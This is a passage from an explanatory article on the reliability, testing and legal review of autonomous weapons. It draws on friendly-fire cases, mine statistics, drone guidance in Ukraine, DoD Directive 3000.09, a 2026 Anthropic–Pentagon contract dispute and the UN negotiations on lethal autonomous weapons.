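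The Army originally advised against using the Patriot's automatic mode, but commanders came to rely on it after it worked against Scuds in 1991. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills officers needed to track aircraft.

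### A gun that fired at a decoy

A Phalanx gun can hit the wrong thing without anyone misreading a screen. On the day of the Dhahran attack, the frigate USS Jarrett, with its Phalanx in automatic mode, was two or three miles from the battleship USS Missouri. The Missouri launched chaff, clouds of radar-reflecting material that decoy missiles. The Jarrett's gun fired at the chaff, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, the battleship's former executive officer estimated four hits. One round went through a thin metal wall and a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

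The Department of Defense says the Jarrett's gun fired the burst during a real missile attack. Cox (2021), in *H059.1 Desert Storm Part 2 (February 1991)*, recounts that attack, in which an Iraqi battery launched two Silkworm missiles at the Missouri in the morning. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the burst later in the day, after a British destroyer mistook smoke from a burning oil well for a sign of another missile. In this version, the Missouri's crew launched chaff against the nonexistent threat, and the Jarrett's gun fired at the chaff.

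In the official account, the gun "malfunctioned" for an unstated reason. It may have had a fault, or the chaff may have met its criteria for a target. In either case, its rules did not stop it from firing with a friendly ship in the line of fire. A designer who pictured a lone ship under attack would have had little reason to include a rule against this. Such a rule would also force the gun to let a real missile through whenever a friendly ship was behind the missile.

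Early explanations of accidents with automated weapons can be wrong. In 1996, a Japanese warship's Phalanx gun shot down an American A-6 aircraft during an exercise. According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, people first blamed a mechanical failure in the gun, but the cause was human error.

### Correct data aboard USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly. The Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* noted that the system's recordings confirmed the aircraft was climbing at an airliner's speed along a civilian air corridor. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* adds that the ship's tapes recorded the airliner's continuous identification signal.

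The crew of the USS Vincennes concluded that Iran Air Flight 655 was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and under severe stress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The crew of at least one other American ship nearby interpreted the same information correctly.

The official investigation found that Aegis "was working exceptionally well" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*), although its displays could have been clearer. The tracking software may have met its specification, but the ship's defences also depended on the screens and the people reading them. Validating the whole system would have required checking whether a frightened crew could see at a glance that an aircraft was climbing.

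The Vincennes's downing of Flight 655 is good evidence for Arkin's argument that machines could avoid some human errors, because a rule against firing at aircraft that climb through a civilian corridor at airliner speed would have spared the airliner. But an enemy who knew the rule could fly the same way, and the Patriot crew shot down the Tornado partly because its descent matched another set of written criteria. A general instruction to trust or distrust the machine would not have helped both crews, since the Vincennes crew needed to trust their computer more and the Patriot crew needed to trust theirs less.

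### Mines and the limits of predictability

A pressure mine has one of the simplest decision policies of any weapon. It detonates when the load on it exceeds a threshold. An engineer can test the trigger in a workshop and predict almost exactly which loads will set it off. Many anti-personnel mines need only 5 to 15 kilograms, so a small child can detonate one. An anti-tank mine usually needs well over 100 kilograms, so a person can often walk over it safely, but a school bus would set it off.

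When a working mine explodes under a child, it meets its specification. The specification is at fault because it uses weight as the trigger, and weight does not distinguish soldiers from civilians. Unless the designers add an end date, the mine also applies the same rule after the war is over. *Landmine Monitor 2025*, an annual survey by campaigners against mines, recorded at least 6,279 people killed or injured in 2024 by mines and other explosives left behind by war, including unexploded shells and bombs. About 90% of those whose status was known were civilians.

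On 18 February 1991, USS Tripoli struck an Iraqi sea mine that detonates on contact. Hours later, USS Princeton set off a Manta, an influence mine that responds to the disturbance a passing ship causes. According to Cox, the explosion set off a second Manta about 350 yards away, which had no ship above it. Both damaged ships were warships, Iraq's intended targets, but a tanker on the same course could have set off the mine that damaged the Tripoli, because contact with a hull does not identify a warship.

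Commanders can compensate for a mine's crude rule by fencing the minefield, recording its position and clearing it later. This protection depends on people maintaining the fence and keeping the map. A weapon that follows a five-step flowchart checks more conditions than a mine does, but its predictability is equally poor evidence that it will spare civilians.

### Trained guidance in Ukraine

Outsiders can check few of the many claims about weapons with trained components in the war in Ukraine. Most of the better-documented claims concern terminal guidance, which steers a weapon during the final part of its flight. An operator finds and marks a target on a drone's video feed, and software then follows the marked object from one image to the next and steers towards it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Because a person has chosen the target, this use does not by itself make the drone a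 lethal autonomous weapon.

In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous guidance in the final approach raised the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The improvement is plausible because jamming often breaks the operator's link to the drone just before impact. However, the figures do not come from a controlled trial in which the same crews attacked similar targets with and without the software. They also measure hits, so a strike on a marked vehicle whose crew had surrendered would count as a success. If the software takes over 400 metres from the target and the drone flies at 20 metres a second, the operator's decision has to remain right for 20 seconds, and the operator may have no way to cancel it.

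Claims that a machine selected the target itself have weaker support. In 2023, *New Scientist* reported that the Ukrainian maker of the Saker Scout said the drone had already carried out attacks without human oversight on a small scale. No independent investigator has published a reconstruction of such an attack. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, which had examined the computer hardware of a Russian drone called the V2U, said the drone could search for and select targets on its own. The agency was describing an enemy's weapon, and examining hardware can show what a drone might be able to do but not whether it chose the target in a particular strike.

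A United Nations panel of experts wrote in 2021 that forces in Libya had used weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which could attack without a data link to the operator. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had selected and killed a person without an operator's involvement, though many newspapers took this as the first killing by an autonomous weapon.

Independent evidence of damage does not establish how well a weapon's guidance software worked. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian airfields with drones hidden in lorries. It said operators flew the drones and software took over when some lost their signal. The service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but American officials told Reuters that the drones hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10. Neither count separates the aircraft hit by drones under manual control from those hit by drones under software control.

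Reports of failure are hard to interpret. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Ukrainian soldiers had stopped using Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, because they crashed and missed their targets. A bad airframe, a jammed radio or a poor recognition network could each cause these failures.

The best-known trained system used in Gaza recommends targets but does not fire, so it falls outside the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported in 2024, citing unnamed intelligence officers, that a program called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said that an internal check had found about 10% of its identifications wrong, and that they sometimes spent only 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike. The Israeli military disputed the account and described Lavender as a database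 for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers were right, human approval gave as little protection against error as it did in the Tornado case.

### What the service record leaves out

Inquiry findings reach the public late and incomplete, if at all. The Defense Science Board published only a summary of its Patriot report and kept the rest classified. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18. The UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* describes a friendly-fire attack on a Royal Marine landing craft in March 2003. Investigators finished their work that December, but their report appeared 26 months later.

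Sometimes a weapon leaves no record of its failure. The Patriots of 1991 had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders refused to attach external ones for fear they might shut the system down. The warning about the clock came from Israeli units that did record their data. A small attack drone destroys its own computer when it hits, so if it strikes the wrong person in enemy territory, the side that launched it may never find out.

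The known accidents do not show whether written or trained policies are safer. Rule-based air defences have been in service for decades longer, so they have had more time to fail and investigators have had more time to find out why. Even for one weapon in one war, the failure rate depends on what it is measured against. The Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, which is 18% of its 11 engagements but only about one for every 20,000 coalition sorties. For drones with trained guidance, nobody publishes comparable counts of engagements, wrongful attacks or civilians the drones passed without attacking.

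## What testing and legal review can establish

Before a weapon enters service, testers can produce some of the counts missing from the service record. They put the weapon through a known number of situations, count the wrongful attacks, and calculate how high the true failure rate could still be. They don't need to look inside the policy, so the method works for a flowchart, a neural network or a mix of both. It also tests the whole weapon, including its perception, whose accuracy is only an assumption in a proof about written rules.

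### Three thousand clean trials

Suppose a weapon makes a wrongful attack with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a wrongful attack to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. If one failure occurs, supporting the 1-in-1,000 claim takes about 4,700 trials.

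The 95% describes the test procedure. A weapon that fails once in 1,000 trials, or more often, has at most a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. But if a manufacturer tests ten versions that each fail once in 1,000 trials, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A failure-free result is much weaker evidence if earlier versions failed and nobody counted them.

Live trials are slow and expensive. If the X-62A's 21 test flights had all tested the same program without a failure, they would have shown, at 95% confidence, only that its failure rate was below about 13%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 300 days at ten trials a day. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a force that makes 20,000 attacks a year should expect 20 wrongful ones.

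A weapon that never fires passes any number of these trials. Testers therefore also have to count how often it ignores a lawful target.

### Enemies, towns and software updates

The calculation assumes that cases in the field resemble the trials and occur in the same proportions. An enemy can deliberately break this assumption. Suppose one civilian lorry in 5,000 has markings that make the weapon mistake it for a military vehicle. A test with 3,000 randomly chosen lorries has a 55% chance of including none with these markings. The bound of 1 in 1,000 would be correct for ordinary traffic, where the failure rate is 1 in 5,000. But an enemy who discovered the markings could paint them on a whole convoy of civilian lorries, and the weapon would misidentify every one.

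Armed forces can hire a team to look for such weaknesses before an enemy does. Any weakness the team finds is useful. If it finds none, the armed forces still can't calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how the team's skill and patience compare with the enemy's.

A change of terrain can weaken the evidence from testing even without an enemy. Suppose 2,900 of the 3,000 clean trials took place in a desert and 100 in towns. A force that moves into a town can rely only on the 100, which support an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate. Repeating trials at the same site can also overstate the evidence. If the 3,000 clean trials instead consist of 100 at each of 30 sites, and the outcome depends entirely on the site, they are equivalent to 30 independent trials and give a bound of about 10%.

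Live tests of surrender have the same limit as simulated ones, because actors surrender only in ways that somebody thought to include.

Retraining creates a new policy that the old trials did not test. Engineers who retrain a network every week would need 3,000 new trials a week to keep the same bound. They could instead replay recordings of the old trials, which is much cheaper. But once they have used the failures in those recordings to correct the network, it may pass only because it has learned the recordings.

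Small changes are easier to assess in written rules than in a learned network. If engineers raise the distance in the flowchart's fourth box from 300 to 400 metres, the weapon's decision can change only for objects between those distances from a protected site, and only from "fire" to "hold fire". The upper bound that earlier trials put on its rate of wrongful attacks therefore still holds under the same conditions. If the engineers instead lower the distance to 200 metres, they can concentrate new trials on objects between 200 and 300 metres from a protected site. Retraining a network may change its response to any input, including inputs the engineers did not mean to affect.

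### When half the flagged objects are not targets

A recognition system can be highly accurate and still be wrong about half of the objects it flags. Suppose it flags 99% of lawful targets and ignores 99% of everything else. If 1 object in 100 is a lawful target, 10,000 objects include 100 lawful targets, of which the system flags 99. It also flags 1% of the other 9,900 objects, which is another 99, so half of the flagged objects are not lawful targets.

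The result depends on how common targets are, which statisticians call the base rate:

| Lawful targets among all objects | Correctly flagged per 10,000 objects | Wrongly flagged per 10,000 objects | Flagged objects that are not lawful targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,950 | 50 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 990 | 90 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 91% |

The system is equally accurate in every row. It can look almost faultless on a test range where half of the vehicles are targets, but in a busy town most of the objects it flagged would be civilian. If 1 object in 100 is a target and at most 1% of flagged objects may be civilian, the system can wrongly flag only about 1 civilian object in 10,000. To demonstrate that rate, testers would need about 30,000 trials on civilian objects alone, with no false flags.

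Flagging an object is one step towards attacking it, and the other checks in the flowchart may still stop the attack. Commanders can also raise the base rate by choosing where to use the weapon. Moving it from a place where 1 object in 100 is a target to one where 1 in 10 is a target cuts the share of wrong flags from 50% to 8%, even if recognition doesn't improve.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

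Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic testing during development and under operational conditions. Testers must analyse unanticipated behaviour and account for enemies who adapt and take realistic countermeasures. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon functions as anticipated and completes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within those limits must stop or obtain more input from an operator.

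The directive sets no maximum failure rate or required number of trials. It calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" and makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

Changes made after initial operational testing require new verification and testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. Testers have to identify any new operating states, meaning new values of the variables that describe the weapon's status. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new test of the whole system. These rules suit a hand-written program with listed states such as "searching", "aiming" and "firing". A retrained network could start mistaking hospitals for warehouses without adding a state to that list, so testers also have to repeat its perception trials.

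The directive does not distinguish between rule-based and learned policies. It applies the general testing requirements to both and adds others for weapons with "AI capabilities", a term its glossary does not define. For these weapons, testers must verify that the AI is robust and that engineers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms on new data. Engineers can then correct faults quickly, but each correction produces a version that was not tested in the earlier trials.

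Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before they enter service. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

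Weapons like the Phalanx do not need this review when an operator supervises them and they defend crewed ships or bases by attacking objects such as missiles. The five-box weapon would not qualify for the exemption if it fired at soldiers. The directive does not cover mines.

Outsiders can't tell how strictly officials apply the review. A 2019 Congressional Research Service report, cited by Human Rights Watch (2023), found no weapon known to have gone through the senior review under the 2012 version of the directive. Asked about this in January 2023, a defence official would not comment on individual weapons.

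### Article 36 and weapons that change

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not prescribe a test method or a maximum failure rate, or require the state to publish its findings. The United States and Turkey have not joined the protocol, but American policy requires legal reviews. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey told the UN expert group that each state should conduct reviews in line with its own obligations.

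Lawyers need to know how a weapon behaves before they can judge it, so their review depends on the tests. They can also limit their approval to certain uses. For example, they might approve the area-defence weapon for a closed military strip but prohibit its use in a town. That approval would hold only while the weapon and its use stayed within the conditions they considered.

A software change may take a weapon outside those conditions without altering its appearance. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, called for a review of modifications that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, wanted to delete "significant" because states could interpret it too permissively.

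The coalition's objection is particularly strong for learned policies. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with almost equal scores can behave differently, so an unchanged average score does not show that retraining had no significant effect. Finding out requires new tests, which are much of the work that the word "significant" was meant to limit. Without that word, though, even correcting a spelling mistake on an operator's screen could require a legal review.

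The US Department of Defense requires legal reviews when autonomous weapons in general are modified, but it requires a new senior review only when the differences are substantial. The department that wants to use the weapon also decides what counts as substantial.

Lawyers could also approve a range of future changes in advance. For example, they might allow engineers to retrain the network as long as the run-time check stays the same and the new version passes a fixed set of trials. This approach would work better for limits on place and time than for distinguishing soldiers from civilians, because the check for that distinction itself depends on trained recognition.

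Weapons that keep learning during use are even harder to review, because the version that attacks may not have existed at the time of the legal review. The December draft would have had states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention.

States have not agreed on rules for modified systems. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, France said the text that the expert group adopted in September 2026 omitted, among other subjects, reviews of modified systems and limits on self-modification. The United States said the group had needed more time to agree on when and how states should review modifications.

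### American policy in 2026

The US military revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new version describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and predicts future ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says that the speed of war and the enemy's own AI may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI and calls for ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

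A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The statement is compatible with the new doctrine, which concerns both present and future systems, and with the Phalanx, which selects and engages targets without AI.

Some targeting experts hope that more automation will prevent mistakes. For example, software could compare a proposed target with public maps and refer any discrepancy to a person. This would help with the flowchart's fourth box if a public map showed a hospital that the military's own map omitted.

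In June, President Donald Trump ordered an updated directive on autonomous weapons to account for rapid advances in AI, according to AP. His memo gave the Pentagon 90 days, which ended in September. By early December, the Pentagon did not appear to have published a replacement, which would leave the 2023 directive in force.

Congress may put some of the directive's requirements into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed in June. The bill would codify the existing review and specify criteria for verification, validation and testing. It would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A flowchart's record could list the answer to each box, while a network's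 could preserve the inputs, outputs and weights, which would let investigators repeat a decision but not necessarily explain it.

The draft would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could supply evidence that service records now lack, especially if the military also recorded how many engagements went as intended. The committee would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work against adaptive enemies, although the department's budget request for the year proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds.

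The Pentagon wants to field unmanned systems faster. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon intends to name a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise such a command, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if legislation does not pass. The milestones Vincent lists cover guidance to the forces, careers in robotics, talks with Congress and the choice of commander, but not testing. If the command speeds up production and software updates, testers will have more versions to examine and less time for each.

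### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Reliability and lawful use were also at issue in a 2026 contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth responded that the company must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful.

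According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, the Pentagon argued that private AI companies should not dictate how the military conducts its operations. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that officials also said commanders could not be certain a restricted model would perform a lawful task when they needed it. Anthropic, by contrast, was concerned that a model might act wrongly without supervision.

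In August, a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In September, a divided appeals court upheld the department's use of a different statute to exclude Claude from its supply chain.

### Predictability in the UN talks

The expert group's December 2025 draft would have prohibited the use of a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. Because the test concerns effects, a weapon does not automatically pass it even if its decision policy is as simple as a mine's.

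The GGE on LAWS also proposed limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. These limits are useful whether the policy is rule-based or learned. If a weapon attacks wrongly once in 1,000 engagements and can attack five times before it needs new authorisation, the chance of a wrongful attack in those five is about 0.5%. Without a limit on engagements, the chance keeps growing with each one.

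A more demanding draft from August 2026 required these weapons to operate in a predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable way, according to a working paper by the ICRC (2026). Explainability could be the hardest of these requirements for a learned policy to meet, whereas a flowchart's record could show which answers led to an attack.

States may have cut that paragraph in the final negotiations. Austria complained that states had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had introduced changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. When the chair presented the adopted text, he mentioned a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, but he did not name the August draft's four qualities.

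Austria, South Africa, Switzerland and Panama wanted to negotiate new rules. Austria argued that without common rules, countries would interpret the law differently and weaken it. Switzerland wanted a legally binding instrument, though it was open to combining binding and non-binding parts. France was willing to accept a negotiating mandate but recognised that other states were not.

Russia saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions. It argued that existing humanitarian law fully applies, that these weapons can reduce harm, and that each state should decide how people control them. Turkey opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument. India asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technologies. The United States wanted more detailed work on how existing law applies and proposed that states voluntarily share how they carry out their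 obligations.

In October, 163 states supported a call in a United Nations committee to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The November conference, however, made decisions by consensus, which allowed a few states to block a binding mandate. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites an account in The Guardian that Russia obstructed stricter limits by prolonging the talks and that the United States did not support binding rules either. The conference left the expert group to recommend whether the eventual instrument should be binding. The ICRC wants that instrument to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people.
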